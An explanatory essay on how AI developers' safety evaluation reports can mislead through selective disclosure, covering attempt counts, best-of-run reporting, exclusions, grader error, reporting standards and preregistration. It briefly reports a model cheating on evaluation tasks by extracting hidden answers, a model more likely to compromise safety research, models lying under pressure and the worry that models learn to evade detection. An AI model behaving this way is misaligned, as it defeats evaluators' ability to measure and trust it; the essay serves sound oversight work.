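Testers may run out of skilled people, computing power or time before a release date, and weak elicitation then makes the model look safer than it is. Readers can look for signs of this in the tools, prompts, time limits and number of attempts that the developer describes. The Future of Life Institute looked for such details in eight developers' reports on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found some for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The last five may have done more than they reported, but readers have no way to know.

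Even the three more forthcoming developers counted attempts differently. Anthropic reported some virology results as "pass@5", which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI used pass@12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests.

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for 5 attempts, 22% for 12 and 64% for 50.

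Both 2% and 64% accurately describe this model. The 2% is the better guide to what happens when someone asks once, and the 64% is the better guide to what a patient attacker can get by asking repeatedly. A developer that reports only the 2% understates the risk from repeated attempts. It could have an innocent reason, such as that most users ask once or that running every prompt 50 times costs 50 times as much.

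A reviewer can't simply convert one figure into the other, because the 64% is based on the assumption that every prompt has the same 2% chance of succeeding. If 2% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating them 50 times still gives 2%. Real sets of prompts probably fall somewhere in between. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal may do better than either calculation suggests. Testers have to make 50 attempts to find out how well a model resists that many.

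### Reporting the best of several runs

Developers may run the same test several times while they repair faulty prompts or adjust the grader. It's natural to report the last run because everything works by then, but if the developer stops once it likes the score, that run may also be the one that benefited most from chance.

Suppose a developer runs 200 prompts ten times on a model whose true failure rate is 2%. Each run contains four failures on average. The chance that a run contains at most one failure, a rate of 0.5% or less, is about 9%. The chance that at least one of the ten runs does so is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. If the limit is 1%, the model fails twice as often as allowed, but the developer would probably have a run with a failure rate of 0.5% or less and could report it without altering any data.

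The highest of a set of noisy measurements was probably lucky as well as good, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 AI benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. This happens even when nobody hides results, because a leaderboard picks out the highest score.

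The 61% also depends on the runs being independent. If all ten use the same 200 prompts and the model always fails on the same four, every run shows 2% and choosing the best one gains nothing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how much similarity between models reduces the effect of selection. In their examples, picking the best of 27 related models requires the same statistical correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

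An outsider usually knows neither how many attempts there were nor how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each possible degree of similarity, how many hidden attempts there could have been without undermining a published result. Many results lack statistical support even assuming no selection. This was true of 391 of 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beat the model ranked just below it.

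Large runs are much harder to exploit. With 1,500 prompts instead of 200, a model with a true failure rate of 2% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of showing 0.5% or less in a given run. Best-of-ten reporting is therefore mostly a worry when the reported run is small. If a developer that normally runs thousands of prompts submits a result for 200, the reviewer should ask how many other runs there were. A run number or an unexplained gap between the test dates may also reveal the selection, but often the report contains no trace of it.

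### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private versions of their models there and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

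The researchers couldn't see how the private versions had scored, so they ran an experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies are within each other's margins of error of around 20 points. That's true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that submits two copies and publishes the higher score benefits from that error.

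LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assume the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects even that to disappear as new users vote.

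The two sides also disagree about whether choosing the best version is a problem. LMArena thinks a good benchmark helps companies find their best model. This is reasonable when the versions really differ in quality, because users benefit if a company releases the better one, but it doesn't justify the part of the score that comes from luck.

LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed by this response and thought it did not address a point in the paper. The rule stops a company from advertising a score for a model nobody can use, but the company can still test several versions and release whichever scored highest.

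Arena later changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that its developer tested privately gets a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A company that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. But companies may still test several versions, and Arena still sends them the results privately. The researchers had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of private versions.

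New votes are a good way to correct a lucky score, though they don't show how many versions a company tried. A safety evaluation doesn't receive new data this way, so a lucky score stays in the report unless someone retests the final model on new prompts.

### Scoring rules

Someone has to decide what counts as harmful help. An answer might name the right chemicals but get the quantities wrong, or begin with a refusal and then give half the instructions. A definition of failure that counts only complete, correct instructions gives a lower failure rate than one that also counts answers like these.

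Developers also have good reasons to change a rule once they've seen it in use. In October 2026, for example, Arena replaced its rules for detecting failed commands by AI agents with a language model that judges each command in context. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors.

The old rules erred in both directions, and Arena announced the change, so readers know not to compare the new scores with the old ones. A change that only removes failures deserves more suspicion, especially if the developer made it after the model missed a target. Signs of such a change include a new definition of failure since the last report, a category such as "partial compliance" that doesn't count towards the total, and a different grader.

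### Excluded runs

Testers exclude runs for many legitimate reasons, such as a crashed server or a broken test. This is harmless if the excluded runs would have failed about as often as the rest. If they failed more often, excluding them lowers the reported failure rate, and a few exclusions can be enough to change the result. If the developer in the invented evaluation excluded 21 of the 40 failures as "ambiguous", it could report 19 failures in 1,979 transcripts, which is 0.96% and within its 1% limit. Readers could notice the exclusions only from the odd total, which they wouldn't see if the developer reported percentages alone.

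METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat runs in which the model cheated. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR published the result for each way of treating these runs.

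| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard method counts the cheating runs as failures, which makes sense because the model didn't solve the task as intended. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours understates its abilities. Counting the runs as successes gives the model the same credit for finding an answer as for working it out.

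Discarding these results was not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. In general, exclusions can change the mix of tests as well as the number, and a reader who sees only an average won't notice.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model probably wasn't far ahead of others, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. If METR had followed its usual method and published only the 11.3-hour figure, nothing in its post would have been false, but readers would have had far too much confidence in it.

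Results can also be selected at publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and didn't change any conclusions because of it. But it warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

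### Printed transcripts and summary wording

Even a preference for short, clear transcripts can bias a report's examples towards safe behavior, since a refusal often takes two lines while a harmful agent run can take hundreds of pages. Signs of selection include examples that all end the same way or all come from one kind of test, with no explanation of how the developer chose them.

The summary is the last point of selection, and probably the most influential, because some decision-makers will read nothing else. Its author has to turn tables into plain sentences and can easily lose qualifications in doing so. The resulting bias usually favours the conclusion the developer has already reached. Bowen and colleagues cite Meta's one-sentence public statement about chemical, biological and similar risks from Llama 3.1, in which the company reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift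 in malicious actor abilities". Meta didn't state there how much uplift would have been meaningful, how hard it had looked or whether the safeguards were on.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims in model cards and evaluation reports and judged only 38% of them well supported. For claims about safety, the figure was 26%. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their dangerous-capability results, which are often strong, indicate safety. A reviewer can check for unsupported claims by looking for a number that supports each adjective in the summary, such as "robust" or "rare".

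Reports often give too little detail to trace any of these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked at 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported a model's score on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators reported an average of 17% of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the developers reported none. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a score for 98% of almost 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark.

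### When selection exaggerates the risk

The same choices can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the invented evaluation, a critic of the developer could publish eight of the 40 failures and leave out the failure rate. Readers might then conclude that the model usually gives harmful help, although it does so in only 2% of the tests. The critic could also quote the 64% chance of a failure over 50 attempts as if it applied to an ordinary conversation, or report the worst of ten runs instead of the best. With 200 prompts per run, the worst run has about a 40% chance of showing a failure rate of at least 4%, double the true rate.

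Researchers also have a reason to report results selectively, since an attack that works makes a better paper than one that fails. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against treating either academic attack papers or developers' safety reports as an unbiased census. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on "scheming" by AI models with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language. It asks researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to use proper control conditions, though it doesn't rule out that models scheme.

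Suppose a transcript shows a model lying to a user after the tester told it to reach its goal no matter what. Without runs that leave out that instruction, a reader can't tell whether the model tends to lie or was doing what it thought the tester wanted. The signs of exaggeration are missing totals, missing comparison runs, and elaborate setups that the report mentions only briefly.

A larger number of alarming transcripts may also mean that someone searched more thoroughly. Outsiders can run attacks on a model with public weights that they can't run on a closed one, so they may find more failures in the open model even if it is no less safe. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and shared incidents of GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer such incidents,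 since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that only counted alarming transcripts would penalize the developers that search most thoroughly and disclose the most.

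## What an evaluation report should state

A reader of an evaluation report should be able to work out what the developer tested, how it got its numbers and what it left out. A reviewer can check for this by looking for eight things:

- the number of transcripts the developer ran, excluded and scored;
- the model version, and which safeguards were on;
- the elicitation methods;
- the number of attempts at each task;
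- the scoring rule, and how often the scorer made mistakes;
- the uncertainty in the results;
- how the developer chose the examples it printed;
- the results it left out, and why.

A missing item may be an oversight, so the reviewer should ask about it before concluding that the developer hid something. A report with all eight items can still describe a bad test, but readers will be able to see that it's bad.

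### The published standards

The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

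STREAM doesn't cover red teaming or human uplift studies. It grades only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of a test. An audit card covers six features: who the testers were, what they tested, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the testers' assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limitations of the findings. For example, a reader could learn from a report that follows STREAM that two graders often disagreed, and from an audit card that both worked for the developer.

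*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short table for people who will never read a full system card. The table lists the abilities and safety risks that the developer tested, with the benchmark, metric and score for each. Dhar and colleagues worry about "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or selectively positive, but their format wouldn't prevent it. They don't require the cards to be complete, because they want them to be easy to write. The developer in the invented evaluation could therefore enter its 0.4% in a safety row, and nothing on the card would show that the multi-turn tests were missing.

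The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, known as AI 800-2. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, built on the draft in July 2026. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, still linked to the draft.

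The Network's guidance is mainly about running tests well. It advises evaluators to:

- include enough test items and trials for the results to be statistically meaningful;
- use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model;
- check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample;
- record every change to the test procedure, with the reason and the effect on the results.

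The last point is the most useful against selective disclosure, because a reviewer could see whether the failure rate fell each time the developer "fixed" the test. However, the guidance excludes tests of safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore does not cover the invented evaluation, which measures how often a model gives harmful help.

Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is right for the test as the developer ran it), external validity (the result also holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else could get the same result). The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the appendix as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, minimize the risk of the model deceiving its testers, and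 match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that developers generally also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The table compares the three reporting formats with the Code. The Code's column combines Appendix 3 with Measure 7.3, which lists the contents of a Model Report.

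| Item | STREAM | Audit Cards | EvalCards | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transcripts | Items run, items in the full test, and how the developer chose a subset | Left to standards for each type of test | No field | General account of how the tests ran |
| Version and safeguards | Both | Whether testers had access without safeguards | New card for each major version | Risk with safeguards on, and risk with full elicitation |
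| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, and limits on time or computing | General account of the setup | Score without worked examples in the prompt, plus any other prompting | State-of-the-art methods, with an account of them |
| Attempts | Number of runs, and whether the score is the best of several | Left to standards for each type of test | Only as part of the metric | General account of how the tests ran |
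| Scoring | Rubric, grader, and agreement with other graders | How to interpret the scores | Name of the metric | Account of the scoring |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar measure | Limitations of the findings | No field | Part of internal validity |
| Choice of examples | Whether the sample question is typical | Not among the six features | No field | At least five random samples per evaluation, plus the most informative transcripts |
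| Results left out | Results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none | Limitations, and reasons for choices | No field | All relevant results |

Only STREAM and the Code deal with the choice of examples. STREAM requires a sample question with an answer, and gives full credit if the developer also states whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. It doesn't require the model's answer to be typical of the model, so a developer could include an average question with an unusually safe response and still get full credit. The Code's random samples protect better against this.

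STREAM also doesn't require developers to count the runs they discarded, though it does require them to explain how they handled ambiguous questions, for instance whether they dropped them. A reviewer should ask for the number of discarded runs separately.

### Scorer error and uncertainty

Reports often describe an automated grader's accuracy by how often it agrees with human experts, which means little when failures are rare. If 2% of transcripts contain harmful help, a grader that marks every transcript as safe will agree with the experts 98% of the time but catch none of the failures. STREAM gives full credit for a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and would be zero for this grader. A reviewer should also ask how many real failures the grader missed and how many safe transcripts it flagged by mistake.

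Even a small rate of grading errors can change the results substantially. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of the 1,960 safe transcripts in the invented evaluation, it would add about 20 false failures to the 40 real ones. Errors can also favour the developer. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders gave better scores to models from their own family, so a report should identify the grader, especially if the developer used its own model.

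STREAM expects a report to state the number of runs, a confidence interval with its confidence level, and the summary statistics that fit the test, often both the mean and the maximum. The mean shows how the model usually performs, but the maximum matters because a single set of working instructions for a weapon can do great harm even if the average answer is useless. In STREAM's made-up example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs but reaches 68.8% in its best one.

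A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If testers stopped after one polite request, a narrow interval would show only that they had precisely measured how the model responds to polite requests.

### Registering the plan in advance

A developer can register an evaluation by publishing the plan, or giving the plan to a credible outsider, before testing begins. The plan should specify the prompts, the model version, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a run. It should also state which results would change the developer's conclusion about the risk. Researchers in several sciences adopted this practice after discovering that many published findings in their fields didn't replicate.

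The threshold is the most important part to set early. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, a developer registers that a score below 60% on a laboratory test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that the model has them, and would require more tests. Without such a plan, the developer could call a score of 55% reassuring because it's low, but also dismiss a score of 65% because the test was easy.

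Registration would have exposed the omission in the invented evaluation. If the plan had listed 1,500 single-turn tests, 500 multi-turn tests and a limit of 1% on the overall failure rate, a regulator could have compared it with the submission and noticed that 500 transcripts were missing. The developer could still have run the test ten times, narrowed its definition of harmful help or excluded 21 failures, but it would have had to explain these departures from the plan.

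A registered plan might have made two of Anthropic's changes to its evaluations clearer. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic decided that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, had become too easy for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Its Claude 4 report then gave the models' results as below the threshold without mentioning that decision. Anthropic had also planned to give models ten attempts at AI research tasks, but later gave them one. It may have had good reasons for both changes, but readers couldn't tell what they were.

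Registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test, or from trying a test privately and registering it only once it knows the model will pass. A registered threshold is also useless if it is too vague for anyone to show that a model crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores cover only the written policies, so the companies may be stricter in practice.

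The main objection to registration is that the most valuable safety testing is exploratory. Red teamers follow hunches, and nobody can register an attack they haven't thought of yet. A tester who has to stick to a registered plan might ignore a worrying response because the plan didn't cover it.

Registration doesn't require developers to plan every test in advance. They can explore freely and label the results as exploratory. A transcript from a red-teaming session shows that a failure is possible. To estimate how common that failure is, the developer can write new prompts of the same kind, register a plan and run them. The developer can also commit beforehand to how long the red team will work and to reporting every serious failure it finds.

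The objection is stronger for elicitation, because testers often have to adjust prompts and tools many times before a model performs well. They can do this on a small set of tasks and then freeze the method before running the rest. When that isn't practical, the next best option is the International Network's record of every change, which at least lets a reviewer see the failed versions. STREAM lets developers revise a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the revision. It requires a report only to state whether the developer registered its interpretation, so a developer that didn't can still earn the credit by saying so.

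### What reviews of real reports found

Real reports leave out much of this information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. For most evaluations, two analysts scored the report separately and settled disagreements with the third. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

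Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so the researchers counted 23 in total. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of them, but individual evaluations did much worse.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met in its best evaluation |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question or full details of the elicitation, and none specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so the typical report was probably worse.

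An evaluation report should state how the test format might affect the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It mentioned that it had used the version in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed a recommendation made after its report, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might make the tie unreliable.

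The survey by Staufer and colleagues covered more reports in less detail. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by both developers and outside evaluators, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points on nine components of an audit card. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only 7 of the 20 specified what access or resources the testers had. Reports from the same company can differ widely in quality. Average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

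These scores measure openness, not quality. A report with no outside review could earn full marks for that component by disclosing this and explaining why. A three-point scale is also too coarse to distinguish a fairly good explanation from a barely adequate one.

Counting headings is even less informative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% of them had safety-specific fields. But these fields often contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or failures. More popular models didn't have more thorough documentation.

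The 2025 forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives examples of the same three developers drawing reassuring conclusions from strong results. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, but the company concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain how it had decided this. For one group of three hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had already passed two of them.

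Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human scores. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that the model beat experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The company could still have been right that the model wasn't dangerous, but readers needed its reasons as well as the scores.

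The post is weaker evidence of how common poor elicitation is, because its author describes those examples as cherry-picked. They do show how large the effect can be. Google DeepMind's score on its one AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable.

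None of the three companies seems to have replied in the comments. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't measure long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do well on them and still be of limited practical use. That's a reasonable position, and a developer that holds it could state it in the report.

A complete report can still mislead through its emphasis. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites a British AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions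 hidden in its inputs and at handling self-harm risks. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but Simula's researchers think it gave these results little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

Whether a headline is too reassuring is partly a matter of judgment. Simula's article also doesn't give the rates behind the figure of seven times, and seven times a tiny rate may still be tiny. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about test data that had leaked into training.

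Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues thought that policymakers, who often lack time and technical training, tend to read evaluation reports for the main points. A reviewer should therefore check the summary against the worst results in the tables, even when the report includes every item on the checklist.

### A complete entry for the invented evaluation

The developer in the invented evaluation could have reported its tests in about a page. The results below are the same as before, and the other details are also invented.

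| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Given to the regulator two weeks before the first test; no changes since |
| Model and safeguards | Same version as the public release, with all its safeguards on; a separate entry covers tests without safeguards |
| Transcripts | 2,000 run, none excluded, 2,000 scored |
| Elicitation | Direct requests in single-turn tests; gradual changes of context in multi-turn tests; no extra training |
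| Attempts | One for each of 2,000 prompts; no other runs of this evaluation |
| Scoring rule | Any usable harmful help is a failure, even if it's partial or follows a refusal |
| Scorer error | A language model graded everything; two experts reread the 40 transcripts it flagged and a random 300 of the rest, and found no mistakes |
| Single-turn result | 6 failures in 1,500, or 0.4% (95% confidence interval: 0.2% to 0.9%) |
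| Multi-turn result | 34 failures in 500, or 6.8% (4.9% to 9.4%) |
| Overall result | 40 failures in 2,000, or 2% (1.5% to 2.7%) |
| Limit | 1% of all transcripts; the model exceeded it |
| Printed examples | Eight refusals that staff chose for clarity; ten random transcripts, five from each type of test; two failures without the dangerous details |
| Results left out | None; the regulator also has all 40 failures in full |

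The developer printed the same eight refusals in its original submission, but now readers know how staff chose them. Readers who expect a different mix of conversations in real use can also calculate their own overall rate from the two separate results.

The entry requires the developer to state which tests the limit covers. In the original submission, readers couldn't tell whether the 1% applied to all the tests or only to the single-turn ones. A developer that wanted it to apply only to single-turn tests would have to write "1% of single-turn transcripts" above a multi-turn failure rate of 6.8%, and most readers would ask why the limit excluded the multi-turn tests.

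The row on scorer error also shows how much doubt remains. The experts found no missed failures in their random sample of 300, but if the grader had missed failures in 1% of the 1,960 transcripts it didn't flag, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. So there could be around 20 more failures, which would raise the overall rate to 3%. The table's confidence intervals don't account for this because they assume every grade is right.

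The summary above the entry should begin by stating that the model gave harmful help in 2% of tests, twice the developer's limit, and mostly in longer conversations. If the developer opened with the 0.4% and left the rest to the table, the report would still include every item, but a hurried official could conclude that the model had passed.

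## What can be inferred from examples the developer chose

A reader can learn almost nothing about how often a model fails from eight refusals that its developer picked out of 2,000 transcripts. In theory, a sceptical enough reader can push the developer to disclose the rest. But this depends on conditions that safety submissions often don't meet, and in experiments many people aren't sceptical enough.

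### Eight clean outputs

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of two models it's dealing with. The safer one gives harmful help in 0.1% of tests and the riskier one in 10%, and the regulator initially considers them equally likely. It then sees eight outputs without harmful help.

If the eight outputs were drawn at random, the chance of getting them is 0.999⁸, or about 99%, from the safer model and 0.9⁸, or about 43%, from the riskier one. The outputs therefore favour the safer model by about 2.3 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to about 70%.

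If the developer chose the eight from 2,000 transcripts, they show only that the model produced at least eight clean outputs in 2,000 attempts. Either model was practically certain to do that, since the safer one would produce about 1,998 and the riskier one about 1,800, so the probability that the model is the safer one stays at 50%. Printing 80 or even 800 clean outputs wouldn't change this. The developer would have to print around 1,850, nearly all the transcripts, before the riskier model became unlikely to have that many (the chance is less than one in 5,000).

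The regulator often doesn't know how the developer picked its examples. If it thinks a random draw and a deliberate choice are equally likely, the eight outputs favour the safer model by only 1.4 to 1, and the probability that the developer's model is the safer one rises to 58%. That figure is too high if developers of riskier models are more likely to choose their examples deliberately.

In the invented evaluation, the developer had 1,960 clean transcripts to choose from, and 466 of them came from the multi-turn tests. It could have added a few multi-turn refusals to make its selection look broader, but readers would have learned nothing more about the failure rate. A random draw of eight transcripts wouldn't have helped much either, because with an overall failure rate of 2%, all eight would be clean about 85% of the time.

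### Why silence can give a developer away

A reader might wonder why a developer printed eight refusals when it could easily have published a failure rate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalised this suspicion in separate papers in 1981. They concluded that a company will voluntarily disclose private information, even if it's fairly bad, as long as readers are sceptical about silence.

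Suppose five developers have models with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each can publish its rate or stay silent, but can't lie. A reader knows the five rates but not which developer has which.

1. If everyone stays silent, the reader assumes that each model has the average rate, 3%.
2. The developers with 1% and 2% look worse than they are, so they publish.
3. The reader now knows that the silent developers have rates of 3%, 4% and 5%, and assumes 4%. The developer with 3% therefore publishes too.
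4. The remaining two average 4.5%, so the developer with 4% publishes.
5. Only the developer with 5% has nothing to gain from publishing, and its silence reveals its rate anyway.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it applies to samples as well as single numbers. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) note in *Strategic Sample Selection* that someone free to submit as many data points as they like effectively discloses them all in equilibrium.

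A regulator that knew about the 500 multi-turn tests in the invented evaluation could apply the argument directly. Because the results are missing, it would assume that the model gave harmful help in all 500 tests, which, together with the six single-turn failures, would make the overall failure rate 25.3%. The developer would then much rather disclose the actual rates of 6.8% in the multi-turn tests and 2% overall, although both are above its 1% limit.

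### Where the argument breaks down

The reader has to know that the evidence exists. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analyzed in 1985 the case where it might not exist. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and their models would also average a 3% failure rate. The developers with rates of 1%, 2% and 3% still publish, but those with 4% and 5% can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that have nothing to report. A reader who reasons perfectly will estimate the silent group's average failure rate at about 3.4%. That's correct for the group, but it makes the model with a 5% rate look much safer than it is.

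The developer in the invented submission benefits from the same ambiguity, because public readers cannot tell that the multi-turn tests took place. A registered test plan or a full list of the tests the developer ran would remove the ambiguity, though somebody would still have to check that the records behind the list were complete.

The reader also has to be able to verify what the developer discloses. If a developer with a 5% failure rate can claim 1% without being caught, a developer whose rate really is 1% gains nothing by publishing it, and the unravelling never starts. Fines for false statements help, as does the European Commission's power to test a model itself. But checking that each printed transcript is genuine doesn't establish that the developer drew them at random, so a statement that it did would need its own check.

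A regulator can also infer a bad result from an omission only if the developer could easily have disclosed the missing information. Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, so a regulator should be much more suspicious of a missing failure rate than of a missing transcript.

### How people read silence in experiments

Even when all these conditions hold, the reader still has to draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

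Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, although the unravelling argument implies that every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it. The argument also implies that receivers should treat silence as a 1, but many weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. If senders hide only the 1s and 2s, equally often, the average hidden number is 1.5. A receiver who treats silence as no information will guess 3, which is twice as high.

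The senders seem to have understood this. Jin and colleagues asked them what they expected receivers to do, and their answers were accurate on average. How much they withheld was closely related to those expectations. Developers could behave the same way without being especially devious, just by noticing that nobody asks about the missing tests.

A laboratory game is a rough guide to how a regulator behaves. Officials have more expertise than most players and can demand further information, but their task is harder in other ways. The receivers always knew that the sender had a number, whereas a regulator may not know that a test exists. The receivers also needed repeated feedback, which is scarce in regulation because an official who reads a few submissions a year may never find out what those submissions left out.

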